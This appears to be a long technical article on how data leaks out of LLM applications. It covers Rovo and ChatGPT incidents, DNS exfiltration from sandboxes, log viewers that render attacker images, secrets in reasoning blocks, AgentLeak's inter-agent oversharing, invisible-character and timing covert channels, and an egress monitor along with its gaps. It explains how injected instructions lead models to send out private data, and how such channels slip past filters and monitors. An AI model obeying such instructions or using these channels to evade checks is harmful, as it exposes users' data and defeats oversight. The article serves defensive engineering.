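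According to The Hacker News (2026), Atlassian's documentation for Rovo's web search setting doesn't specify whether the setting covers addresses that Rovo composes and opens itself. An administrator who turns off web search may well expect Rovo to stop contacting the web. A developer can avoid this confusion by sending every tool's traffic through one connection and applying the setting there. The setting would then also apply to any tool added later.

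PromptArmor reported the flaw on May 23, 2026 and published it on August 5, when Rovo was still vulnerable. The Hacker News found no sign of a fix as of August 8. It also noted that no one had independently reproduced the attack with web search turned off.

Varonis found a different way to deliver instructions to Rovo, using a link to the assistant with a prompt that ran when a logged-in user clicked it. It called the attack RovoBlast. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* explains that the data left through Rovo's research agent, which can browse any website. The activity log looked much like that of ordinary research.

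Atlassian fixed RovoBlast on July 8, 2026. The Hacker News reports that neither research team said whether the fix affected the path PromptArmor had found. Neither team reported an attack on a real organisation.

### Network limits on code sandboxes

An agent that can run code can contact a server without a web tool by writing a program to do it. Developers therefore run model-written code in a sandbox, commonly a container, which separates the code's files and processes from the rest of the machine. But containers often have internet access by default, so code that can't read the developer's files may still send out any file the user has uploaded.

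The strictest rule allows no network connections. A6, one of the coding agents that Lee and colleagues tested, enforces this with seccomp, a Linux feature that blocks selected requests from a program to the operating system. Blocking all connections suits code that does calculations or makes charts from uploaded data, but it also prevents code from downloading software packages, which coding agents often need.

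A developer can supply common packages in advance or allow connections to a few named hosts. It is best to enforce the list of hosts with a proxy outside the sandbox and block every other route. If the list is only a setting inside the sandbox, the code may be able to change or ignore it. The list also needs the checks described for web pages, because code can upload a file to a stranger's account on a permitted host, as Claude did in the attack through Anthropic's file store.

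These limits apply only to code inside the sandbox. If the same agent has a web tool that runs on the application's server, the code can write its results to a file, and the model can read the file and put the results in a web request. The web tool needs its own restrictions, or the application can send the tool's traffic through the same proxy.

### Name lookups

To connect to a host by name, a program first looks up the host's numeric address through the Domain Name System (DNS) by sending the name to a server called a resolver. If the resolver doesn't already have the answer, it queries the server responsible for that domain, which the domain's owner controls.

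A program can leak private text through a DNS lookup by putting the text in front of a domain name and looking up the result. The domain's owner can accept lookups for any name under it, and so receives the text. The program doesn't need to connect to anything afterwards, so a firewall that blocks all web connections won't prevent the leak if lookups still work.

A full domain name can have about 250 characters. If 200 of them are available for data and each can be one of 32 symbols, one lookup carries 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. A 10,000-byte document would need 80 lookups, which a program could make in seconds.

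Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes using DNS lookups to get data out of the sandbox in which ChatGPT runs code. A single malicious prompt could make ChatGPT send out the user's messages and uploaded files without a warning. The publisher of a customised version of ChatGPT could have built in the same behaviour. OpenAI's documentation said the sandbox couldn't make direct outbound requests, according to VPN Central's *ChatGPT flaw allowed silent data exfiltration*, but the sandbox could still resolve domain names.

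The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the problem on February 20, 2026, and that there was no evidence of malicious use. OpenAI's statement about direct requests may have been literally true, since the resolver passed the data on, but users would have taken it to mean that their files couldn't leave.

A sandbox with no permitted hosts doesn't need DNS, so the developer can remove its access to any resolver. If the code needs a few hosts, it can pass the hostname to a proxy, which does the lookup. The proxy has to check the hostname against the allowlist before the lookup. If it looks up the address first and checks that instead, any data in the hostname will already have left in the DNS query.

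The allowlist should contain complete host names wherever possible. An entry that permits every name under a domain also permits names with data encoded in them, which is dangerous if an outsider controls any part of that domain. The sandbox's firewall should also block direct connections to outside DNS resolvers, including encrypted lookups that resemble ordinary web traffic.

A developer should also log refused lookups and stop a session that produces many of them, since code that needs only a few known hosts is unlikely to look up others.

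## Logs, files, memory and messages between agents

Applications store much of what a model writes in logs, files, saved memories and messages between agents. An engineer, a customer or another model may read this output later, and the application often doesn't filter it again before they do. A firewall can stop running code from sending data, but it doesn't protect stored data that someone opens later.

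Suppose the refund assistant writes a customer's card number in an answer. The filter blocks the answer and the staff member sees an apology instead, but the card number is still in the log, where an engineer investigating the block will find it.

### What a trace records

A trace is the group of log entries that belong to one request. Developers use traces to work out why an application gave a wrong answer, so they tend to record as much as they can. For the refund question, the sequence might be:

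1. The application records the question, the search query and the passages it retrieved.
2. It records the full input to the model, including the system prompt.
3. It records the model's raw response, with any tool calls and reasoning text.
4. It records each tool's result, then the input and response of the next model call.
5. The output filter checks the final answer, and the application records the decision.
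6. The application sends the browser either the answer or a standard refusal.

The raw answer is in the log before the filter runs, so blocking it affects only the last step.

Traces also store the same data repeatedly, because an application usually resends the whole conversation with each model call. If a card number enters the conversation between the second and third of ten calls, the log contains it in eight inputs. Anyone who has to delete that customer's data must find all eight copies, plus the tool result that the number came from.

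AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a Bedrock log in which each entry contains the full request and response, the time, the model and the caller's identity. Logging is off by default. Once a developer turns it on, AWS stores the logs until the developer deletes the logging configuration.

Bedrock's guardrail can mask names and card numbers in an answer, but AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* warns that the masking doesn't apply to Bedrock's model invocation logs. Their input field contains the original request, whatever the guardrail did. AWS recommends masking the logs separately with a data protection feature in CloudWatch, its log service.

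A developer who follows that advice should also look at S3, AWS's file store, because Bedrock can send requests and responses larger than 100 KB there as separate objects, which a CloudWatch mask doesn't cover. An assistant that reads long documents could easily exceed 100 KB, which is roughly 17,000 English words.

Like masked content, blocked content can end up in logs. According to AWS's *Create your guardrail*, everything the guardrail blocks appears as plain text in the invocation logs, which customers can turn off. Kong makes a gateway that passes requests between applications and models, and its *Log blocked request and response content* explains how to record the original text of anything a Bedrock guardrail blocks. The text then goes wherever the gateway's logging plugin sends it.

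Developers have a good reason to log blocked text, since they can't tell false alarms from real ones without seeing it. But a log of blocked text is more sensitive than an ordinary log, because it collects the worst output in one place.

Logs often have more readers than the conversations they record. A staff member may be able to open only their own customers' records, but an engineer with access to the log can read everyone's. An outside monitoring company may also have a copy. Models also read logs. If a developer asks a coding agent why some requests failed, the agent may follow instructions that an attacker put in those requests.

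### A log viewer that displayed a blocked answer

PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes data that leaked through the log after the application had blocked the answer. PromptArmor built a mock version of the tools banks use to verify customers' identities. The tool combined a customer's personal and financial details with material from the web, including one source that contained hidden instructions.

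When the user asked a question, the model wrote an image whose URL included the customer's details. A second model, acting as a judge, flagged the answer, so the application didn't display it. A developer would normally investigate by opening the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer. The viewer rendered Markdown, so the developer's browser requested the image, which sent the details to the attacker's server.

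None of the application's defences could have prevented this, because its sanitizer and CSP apply only to its own pages and the log viewer was a page on OpenAI's website. Blocking the answer made the leak more likely, because developers are more likely to review flagged conversations than ordinary ones. PromptArmor points out that a sanitizer can have the same effect. If it removes an image and leaves an odd, empty answer, the user may click "thumbs down", which sends the conversation for review.

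PromptArmor found the same flaw in the previews that developers use to test new agents and in a starter app that OpenAI supplies. It reported the flaw on November 17, 2025, and the company that screens reports for OpenAI closed the report as not applicable on December 4. OpenAI confirmed the flaw after PromptArmor published its account, and reopened the report on January 22, 2026 with a fix under way. PromptArmor doesn't say whether the fix was completed.

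The same fault can occur in any dashboard, support tool or review queue that displays model output. The simplest protection is to show logged output as plain text, without loading images or making links clickable. Reviewers usually need to see exactly what the model wrote, and rendering hides the link and image addresses.

### Secrets in shared session logs

Developers sometimes publish logs, for example to show how a coding agent solved a problem. They may remove passwords first, but they can't remove sensitive data from parts of the log they can't read.

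Several providers hide a model's reasoning but return it to the application as an encrypted block, which the application sends back with its next request. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues recovered the text of 315,320 such blocks found in public repositories, and in it they found 182 credentials and 367 items of personal data. Genuine user sessions alone contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses.

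The rate is low, at about one credential for every 1,700 blocks, but a long session can contain many blocks. Some of the personal data came from the model's saved memory and had never appeared in the user's input, so a developer who reread every message before publishing would have had no reason to suspect it was there.

The recovery method worked with most of the models the researchers tested in July 2026, and the researchers have reported it to the providers. Developers can delete the encrypted blocks from a log before sharing it. If they have already published a log, they should replace any key that the model had access to, since deleting the log doesn't remove copies that others have made.

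### Generated files

Many assistants write documents, spreadsheets, web pages and code. The model often supplies a file's contents as a tool-call argument, which Bedrock's guardrail doesn't check. AWS gives the example of a customer's email address that stays unmasked when the model passes it to a file-writing tool. AWS documents this gap but doesn't connect it with any incident. In the attack that Oasis Security demonstrated on Claude, a file carried stolen data.

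Scanning the finished file is harder than scanning an answer. Current Word and Excel files are compressed archives, so a pattern matcher that searches the raw bytes will probably find nothing. The application has to unpack the file and extract its text, including comments, hidden sheets, speaker notes and document properties. Checking the text before the application builds the file is easier, but misses anything a template or program adds afterwards.

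A file can also take effect somewhere the developer doesn't control. A web page that the user saves and opens later is not covered by the chat page's CSP, so its images and scripts load under whatever rules apply where it is opened. Code runs with the permissions of whoever starts it, perhaps months later on a company server. Developers have to base their checks on what the program that opens the file will do with it, as OWASP recommends for other output.

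A file's intended reader may also change. Suppose the refund assistant writes a case summary for staff that includes internal notes about suspected fraud. If someone later attaches the file to an email to the customer, the notes leak. A check at creation would miss this because the file is acceptable for staff, so the email tool has to check its attachments.

### Persistent memory

Some assistants save notes about a user and add them to the model's input in later conversations. An attacker whose instructions reach the model in June can therefore use a fact saved in March.

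Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* demonstrated this with ChatGPT, which loaded information about earlier chats into its system prompt. Injected instructions could make ChatGPT send that information to a site that OpenAI's address check treated as safe, and the attack worked if the attacker could read what the site received. Rehberger had reported some gaps in the check in October 2024, but they were still open when he built the attack. Tenable's *HackedGPT* also reported that attackers could steal private information from users' ChatGPT memories. It described seven flaws and techniques, including persistence, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has fixed them all.

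Memory weakens a common defence against data theft, which is to avoid combining private data, untrusted content and outward communication in one conversation. For example, an assistant could read a salary file in a conversation with no web access and save a note about it. A later conversation with web access would load the note, and a malicious page could then make the assistant send it out. Each conversation would look safe to a developer who examined it separately.

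A false or malicious note can do lasting damage because the application may load it into every later conversation. An application should check each note before saving it, record its source, and keep each user's notes separate. It should also leave notes from private documents out of conversations with access to outside servers.

### How AgentLeak counts a violation

Applications increasingly divide work among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools. A coordinating agent might read a customer's file and then ask a second agent to book a courier. That request is model output, but the user normally doesn't see it.

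In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much private data messages between agents contain. They wrote 1,000 scenarios, 250 each for healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and ran them on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral AI, which gave 4,979 runs after they excluded 21 that failed. In each run, a single agent attempted the scenario once, and a coordinator with a worker attempted it once.

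Each scenario has a vault of private fields (median 29) and an allowed set of fields the task requires (median 3). Two experts rated each field, and a field entered the allowed set only if both considered it at least probably required. A path leaks if it contains a vault field outside the allowed set. For instance, an agent that schedules appointments needs a patient's name and preferences. If the coordinator also sends it the diagnosis, that is a violation, even though no outsider has received anything.

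The paper is inconsistent about this rule. According to the main text, some fields may be allowed in messages between agents, but the table of definitions treats all vault data as unauthorised for internal sharing. Under the table's definition, even giving the scheduler the patient's name would be a violation, which would inflate the leak rate for messages. The software also recorded only whether each path leaked, so a run that passed on one unnecessary phone number counts the same as one that passed on a whole medical record.

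Three methods detected the leaks: a search for unique planted strings, pattern matching for identifiers such as card numbers, and a small language model used to detect reworded facts. In a separate test, the model missed 7.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages. A human expert agreed that 94 of 100 detected leaks were real.

The paper attributes 82% of leaks to rewording, such as "being treated for diabetes" in place of a diagnosis code. That percentage probably comes from a sample, because the counts behind it add up to 226 leaks, while more than 3,400 runs leaked. It still suggests that pattern matching alone would miss many leaks.

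### What AgentLeak found

The benchmark can record seven paths, but the researchers tested only three of them at scale.

| Path | Extent of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 4,979 runs | 27.2% leaked |
| Messages between agents | 4,979 runs | 68.8% leaked |
| Shared memory | 4,979 runs | 46.7% leaked |
| Tool arguments | 100 scenarios per model | 62% to 86% leaked, depending on the model |
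| Logs | 100 scenarios per model | More than tool arguments; 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Tool results | One demonstration run per model | One leaked item in each run |
| Generated files | Supported by the software | No rate given |

In all, 68.9% of runs leaked on at least one of the first three paths. The final output leaked in only 27.2% of runs, so an audit of final outputs alone would miss leaks in another 41.7%, or 2,076 runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this as missing 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all 4,979 runs, including those with no leak. Among the runs that leaked, the audit would miss about 60% (41.7 ÷ 68.9).

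| Model | Final output leaked | Messages leaked | Leaked only where an output audit doesn't look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |

Messages between agents leaked more than final outputs for every model and in every domain. GPT-4o had the second-lowest leak rate in final outputs but the second-highest in messages, so a low output rate can be misleading. The gap was widest in healthcare, where 62.4% of runs leaked only internally, compared with 24.6% in corporate work. All five models date from 2024, so figures for current models may differ.

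Attacks made little difference. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs with no attacker, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one. The agents shared too much mostly because they passed on the whole context of a task, and a detector for malicious instructions wouldn't prevent that.

In smaller tests of four agent frameworks without attacks, messages leaked in 28% to 35% of runs. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers attribute the higher rate in the main experiment to its attacks, but this contradicts their own figure of 69.3% for runs without attacks. Differences between the scenarios or setups are a more likely cause.

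A single agent leaked in its final output more often than the pair did (43.2% versus 27.2%). The researchers acknowledge that the coordinator also had more structured instructions, so this difference doesn't show that dividing the work protects the output. They also report that using two agents increased total exposure by a factor of 1.6, but that figure compares three paths for the pair with one for the single agent, leaving out the single agent's logs and tool arguments.

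On a separate set of scenarios, an output sanitizer cut leaks in the final output from 48% to 1% but left the internal leak rate at 31% because it never read the internal messages. The researchers also built a filter that removed fields outside the allowed set from messages and memory. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the tasks that failed because of the filter required agents to share data legitimately. Forbidding agents to share any sensitive data lowered task completion much more, to between 35% and 65% in a test of 50 scenarios.

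### When an internal message becomes a disclosure

A developer could correctly object that a message between two agents in the same application is not a leak, because exfiltration in the ordinary sense depends on who receives the data, and here nobody new does. El Yagoubi and colleagues largely accept this. They distinguish between breaking a rule against unnecessary sharing, raising the risk of a breach, and causing an actual breach, and they claim to measure mainly the first.

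They take their stricter standard from data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for a given purpose. They suggest that oversharing between agents might violate such laws, but call the legal status of these messages an open question.

The objection is strongest when both agents run on the same machine, use the same model provider, have the same tools and permissions, and keep no record of the message. Few applications meet all these conditions, and each one they fail to meet gives someone else a way to obtain the data.

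| Difference | Who can obtain the data | When it becomes a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Another company runs the second agent | That company | When the message arrives |
| The second agent uses a different model provider | That provider | When the agent calls its model, unless the provider is entitled to the data |
| The application logs the message | Anyone with access to the log | When someone not entitled to the data can read it |
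| The second agent reads untrusted pages and can contact outside servers | An attacker | When the agent sends the data out |
| The message goes into memory shared between users | Other users | When the application loads it into another user's conversation |

The 68.8% therefore measures how often data travelled further than the task required, not how often outsiders received it. An application could have a high rate without a breach. Sharing less data between agents still helps prevent breaches, because the courier agent can't be tricked into revealing a bank account number it never had. The coordinator can send it a fixed set of fields, such as an order number and a delivery address, instead of a free-text summary of the case.

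### How much to log

Removing private data from logs can destroy the only evidence of a leak. When Rovo opened an address containing company data, the reopened chat showed no trace of the request. Without a record of it, the company couldn't have found out what data had left or which customers to warn. According to Prowler, a tool that checks cloud accounts for unsafe settings, missing records slow the response to an incident. It recommends turning on Bedrock's invocation logging, encrypting the logs, restricting access to them and limiting how long they are kept.

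Gaps in logs are easy to overlook. OpenAI (2026) reported that a missing configuration setting had stopped some of its API audit logs from being written. OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of entries and learned of the problem from customers on February 19. Its engineers deployed a fix in a little over two hours, but it restored logging only from then on. By design, Bedrock's logging records calls through one AWS endpoint but not through another, `bedrock-mantle`. A developer can detect both kinds of gap by regularly comparing the number of log entries with the number of model calls.

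One compromise is to keep two logs. The first records details such as the time, user, tool, destination host and number of characters sent, but not the content. Many engineers can use it, and the company can keep it for a year or more. The second contains the full text, including complete web addresses, which may contain the stolen data. Only a few investigators can open it, and the company deletes entries after a fixed period.

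Some developers replace each secret in the first log with a hash, a fixed-length code calculated from the secret, so that they can search for it without storing it. An ordinary hash gives little protection to a card number. An attacker who knows the six digits that identify the bank has only nine left to guess, because the last of the 16 digits is a checksum calculated from the others. A computer can quickly hash all one billion possibilities and find the match. A keyed hash, which also requires a key stored outside the log, prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

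The retention period for the second log should depend on how long leaks take to discover. If a company deletes the text after 30 days and learns of a leak after 60, it will know which server received data and roughly how much, but not whose data it was.

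## Hidden characters, encodings and message timing

Suppose the refund assistant can email only the company's courier, and a pattern matcher scans every message for card numbers and access keys. The assistant could write "Please collect the parcel on Tuesday" and encode a customer's details in the same email using characters that screens don't display. The scanner would find no secret, and a manager who read the email would see nothing odd, but an attacker with access to the courier's mailbox could recover the details.

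An allowlist checks where a message goes, and a scanner checks for content specified in advance. Neither limits how much information an ordinary-looking message can carry. Any feature the model can vary and an outsider can observe can carry information, just as a choice among permitted links does.

A covert channel sends information deliberately, while a side channel leaks it unintentionally, as when the length of an encrypted message reveals something about its content. In an LLM application, the sender on a covert channel is usually a model following injected instructions, and the receiver is an attacker who knows what to look for. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) uses the terms differently. It calls anything hidden in a message's content a covert channel and anything in its timing or size a side channel, even if an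 attacker deliberately controls the timing.

| Carrier | Defence | What the defence can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Remove them | Some languages and emoji |
| Look-alike letters | Replace them with the usual letter | Text in other alphabets |
| Order of fields or files | Sort them | Data in which order has a meaning |
| Spacing and punctuation | Reduce to a standard form | Program code and tables |
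| Encoded text | Decode and scan it, or block it | Legitimate attachments and identifiers |
| Choice of words | Rephrase the message | Tone, and sometimes meaning |
| Images and audio | Remove fine detail | Quality |
| Message size and timing | Pad messages and send them on a schedule | Speed and bandwidth |

Unicode tag characters mirror the ordinary keyboard characters, but browsers don't display them. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) cites an August 2024 report that Microsoft had fixed a flaw that let attackers use invisible characters to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

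Encoded text can also get disallowed content past a filter. AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes users who try this by asking a model to write harmful content in base64, Morse code or another encoding. A filter can decode the common formats before it classifies the text. An application that never needs long encoded passages can refuse them.

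### Normalising text

Normalisation converts different ways of storing the same text into one standard form. *Data interference* (2025) explains that Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalents should always look and behave the same, such as an "é" stored as one character or as an "e" plus an accent. Converting them to one form removes a way to carry hidden data without losing anything. Compatibility equivalents share an abstract meaning but may look or behave differently, so converting them can damage the text, for example by changing 10² to 102.

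Neither conversion removes every carrier. Both leave the Latin and Cyrillic letters "o" distinct, and trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* points out that NFKC, the stronger conversion, leaves tag characters in place. The application needs its own rules for look-alike letters and tag characters.

Metere considers removing invisible characters lossless, on the grounds that they have no legitimate use in an agent's text. That is true of most English text but not of every language. According to *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes software for cleaning up scanned books, the zero-width space marks possible word and line breaks in Thai, Khmer, Myanmar and Japanese. Persian spelling uses another invisible character to keep letters from joining. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* notes that tag characters still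 act as modifiers in some special sequences, such as the Scottish flag emoji. A rule for look-alike letters that turned every Cyrillic "o" into a Latin one would corrupt Russian text, so it is safer to apply the rule only to words that mix alphabets.

The scanned-book software keeps a lightly normalised text for readers and uses a heavily normalised copy only to detect duplicate passages. An output filter could similarly scan a heavily normalised copy, in which a disguised key is easier to match, and send a lightly normalised one.

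*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the text before and after normalisation and logging whatever was removed. In an English-language application, an email that loses forty invisible characters deserves investigation.

### Metere's egress monitor

Metere proposes sending all of an agent's outgoing text through one checkpoint that applies several techniques in a fixed order:

1. Normalise the text, so that every later stage reads the same form.
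2. Block credentials and any values that the application has tagged as sensitive.
3. Estimate how many hidden bits the message could carry, and flag near-copies of earlier messages.
4. Standardise spacing and repeated punctuation.
5. Standardise synonyms, contractions and sentence forms, or have a second model rephrase the whole message.
6. Add a random delay, then apply limits on rate, volume and timing.

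Each stage can pass, rewrite, delay or cancel the message. The estimate comes before the heavier rewriting so that it reflects what the agent tried to send. If an enforcing stage crashes, the monitor cancels the message, but if the rephrasing model is unavailable, the text goes through unchanged.

The monitor also gives each destination a budget of hidden bits that refills at a steady rate. Base64 text, for example, counts as 6 bits per character. If the budget is 1,200 bits and refills at 100 bits an hour, a 200-character block uses all of it, and another 50 characters then have to wait three hours. Harmless attachments use up the budget too, because the estimates are deliberately high. Each destination has its own budget, so a developer may want an overall limit as well.

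Metere argues that the budget limits even unknown encodings, but the budget can count only what the scanner detects. The scanner checks for randomness, encoded blocks and text that doesn't compress well. A fluent sentence whose words form an attacker's code could easily pass as ordinary prose.

Images and audio go through separate stages that remove fine detail, unless a trusted program has signed the file. A signature doesn't show whether private data influenced the output, as with GitHub's signed image addresses in CamoLeak.

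### Measuring what still gets through

Metere measures the remaining leak, or residual capacity, as mutual information. This is the amount that the received bit *Y* reveals about the sent bit *X*:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*,*y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*,*y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

The sum runs over every pair of sent and received values. Here *p*(*x*,*y*) is how often a pair occurs, and *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*) is how often it would occur if the two bits were unrelated. If they are unrelated, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the total is 0 bits.

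Suppose the attacker sends 0 and 1 equally often, and the receiver reads 75% of the bits correctly, whichever was sent. The two correct pairs of sent and received bits each have a probability of 0.375, and the two wrong pairs each have a probability of 0.125. If the sent and received bits were unrelated, each of the four pairs would have a probability of 0.25. The mutual information is therefore 0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5, or about 0.19 bits per bit sent. Even with ideal error correction, sending a 128-bit key would take about 680 bits. The mutual information falls to zero at 50% accuracy but rises to a full bit at 0%, because the receiver can then reverse every answer to get the correct one.

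In a small sample, chance patterns make the measure too high, so Metere subtracts a correction, which for single bits is about 0.72/*N*, where *N* is the number of pairs recorded.

The measure covers only what one particular receiver recovered. A better receiver might find information in the same messages, so a result of zero shows only that this receiver recovered nothing.

### Results from the author's own encoders

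Metere's company, Enclawed, builds the monitor, and the results come from fifteen encoders written for the paper. When every stage of the monitor was enforcing, fourteen of them conveyed no measurable information. The fifteenth encoded data in the average brightness of images, a channel the monitor limits to 3 bits per image by default.

The default settings for text are much weaker because they enable only normalisation and the credential block. They stopped data hidden in invisible characters, look-alike letters and the ordering of fields, but spacing, punctuation, synonyms and encoded blocks still carried everything the attacker sent. The monitor flagged all of these attempts in its log, which helps an investigator but doesn't stop the data from leaving.

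These tests show that the monitor stops the encodings it was built to stop. Encoders written by other people might get past it, and Metere invites others to add them. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often the stages damage ordinary messages, so it can't support the claim that the default settings produce no false positives.

An agent can deliberately signal through the timing of its messages. Rounding the send times left about a fifth of this channel open. Releasing messages at a fixed interval reduced the measured leak to zero, but only for an agent that sends often enough to fill every slot. An observer can still notice an empty slot, and the dummy messages needed to fill it are off by default. Metere accepts that the choice between sending and staying silent always leaks at least one bit.

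### Whisper Leak

Message size and timing can also reveal a conversation when nobody is trying to send hidden data. Encryption hides the words of a streamed answer but not the size or arrival time of each piece. If a provider sends one token at a time, the sizes track word lengths. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Weiss and colleagues used those lengths to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%.

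In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether an eavesdropper, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, could recognise a topic from encrypted traffic alone. They used a language model to generate 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

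They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% here. The best scores ranged from 71.2% for Amazon's Nova Lite to 100% for Mistral Large. The paper says 17 models exceeded 98%, but its table shows only 12 clearly above 98% and 17 above 97%.

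The researchers also projected the classifiers' performance if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they report 100% precision while catching up to 20% of the target conversations. They warn that this is an extrapolation, and the sample was far too small to confirm it. Even a classifier with no false alarms on the 11,716 background questions could have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.026%, at 95% confidence. Per 10,000 conversations, that rate would produce 2.6 false alarms and 0.2 correct detections, a precision of about 7%.

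The target topic was also very narrow. Most of the 100 questions have much the same answer, so the classifiers may have learned the pattern of one typical reply. A broad topic such as political dissent would probably be harder to recognise, though the researchers found that more training data improved the attack.

### Repairs to streamed traffic

McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to make changes or didn't respond. OpenAI's fix adds random text of varying length to each streamed piece, and Microsoft and Mistral adopted similar padding.

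Padding reduced the attack's score against Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) nevertheless describes the remaining risk as no longer practical. That is plausible for mass surveillance. In the main experiment, the attack scored 93.4% against the same model, but when the classifier caught a tenth of the target conversations, its projected precision was only 2.3%. The paper's conclusion is less reassuring for someone already under suspicion, because their conversations are much more likely to concern the topic.

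*NetEcho* (2025) examined such defences in seven deployments, called them ineffective and reported an average success rate of 95% in recovering conversations. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, found that hiding one feature leaves others exposed. Identifying which of ten equally likely models is in use takes 3.32 bits of information, and they estimated that the sizes of traffic bursts revealed 3.02 bits. They identified which of six kinds of request a user had made in 67.4% of cases from response traffic alone, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They ran the models on their own server, and their classifier was given every possible answer in advance, so an eavesdropper on real traffic would probably do worse.

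Stronger padding uses much more bandwidth. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) puts the bandwidth overhead of sending data at a constant rate above 100%. Sending several tokens together uses less bandwidth and worked well for most of the models in McDonald and Bar Or's simulations, but for GPT-4o mini, groups of five lowered the attack's score only from 98.2% to 94.8%.

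iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no sign that anyone has used Whisper Leak outside research. That is weak evidence of safety, because an eavesdropper who only records traffic leaves no trace in the provider's logs.

According to OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, padding is on by default, and developers can turn it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network. The setting covers the connection between OpenAI and the application's server. If that server streams the answer to a browser, the second connection needs its own padding or has to send the text in larger pieces. An output filter that releases text in chunks of 200 tokens already hides much of the detail about individual token lengths.

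### Which applications need these defences

Most developers should first close the ordinary paths, such as chat windows that load images from any host and web tools that open any address. An attacker has no reason to use a hidden channel while one of these is open. An image address with 1,000 free characters from an alphabet of 64 carries 6,000 bits in one request, while a hidden channel that carries one bit per message would need 6,000 messages.

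Some measures are easy enough to adopt straight away. Any application can remove invisible characters that its languages don't need, decode common formats before scanning, and leave its provider's padding on. Padding matters most for services that discuss health, law or politics with people whose network may be monitored, even if the model can't access stored private data.

A full monitor with bit budgets suits an agent that handles short, very valuable secrets, reads untrusted material and regularly sends messages that outsiders can see, such as one that has access to signing keys and answers questions in a public forum. If the task allows it, replacing the agent's free text with a few fixed replies would limit the leak more reliably than rephrasing the text. Releasing messages at fixed times suits scheduled reports better than live chat, where users would notice the delay.

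## Finding every output path in an application

Developers can only check an output path if they know it exists. They usually know their chat window well, but they may forget that error reports go to another company or that the phone app has its own renderer. A written inventory helps them find these paths. It takes four steps:

1. List the sinks.
2. For each sink, work out what the model's output can change there.
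3. Record who can observe each change.
4. Identify the check between the model and that observer, if there is one.

In an invented example, support staff at an online shop chat with an assistant in a web browser or a phone app. The output filter checks only the assistant's answers in this chat. The assistant can also search customers' tickets, open a ticket in full, and draft emails that a staff member reads before sending. The application logs every model call, and engineers read the log in a web dashboard. When a tool call fails, an error reporter sends the call's arguments to an outside monitoring company, which posts an alert in the engineers' Slack channel.

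OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that an attacker needs both a sink and a source, which is a way to influence the system. Here the source is a ticket, because any customer can write one.

### Listing the sinks and tracing what reaches them

AppSec Labs, a security testing company, asks its clients to identify every consumer of model output, including the interface, downstream services, logs, notifications and generated documents. Slides from a course at UT Austin add shells, code hosting services and cloud APIs. These lists are useful reminders, but the application's own code is a better guide. A developer can find every model call in the code and follow the response until the program discards it or passes it on.

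Taint analysis automates this kind of search by marking data at its source and following it through a program. But *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that two widely used tools, CodeQL and Semgrep, don't treat a model's response as a source, so they lose any flow that passes through the model. A developer who uses such a tool has to mark the response as a source.

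The developer also needs to know which inputs can reach the response. It is safest to assume that all of them can. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined model calls from 2,103 groups of related open-source repositories and found that 12–14% of the inputs did not reach the output, so this assumption adds some unnecessary entries but never misses a real one. The paper's tool removes 44–66% of the unnecessary entries while missing about 1% of the real ones. That could be worthwhile for a large codebase, but an inventory of a dozen paths doesn't need it.

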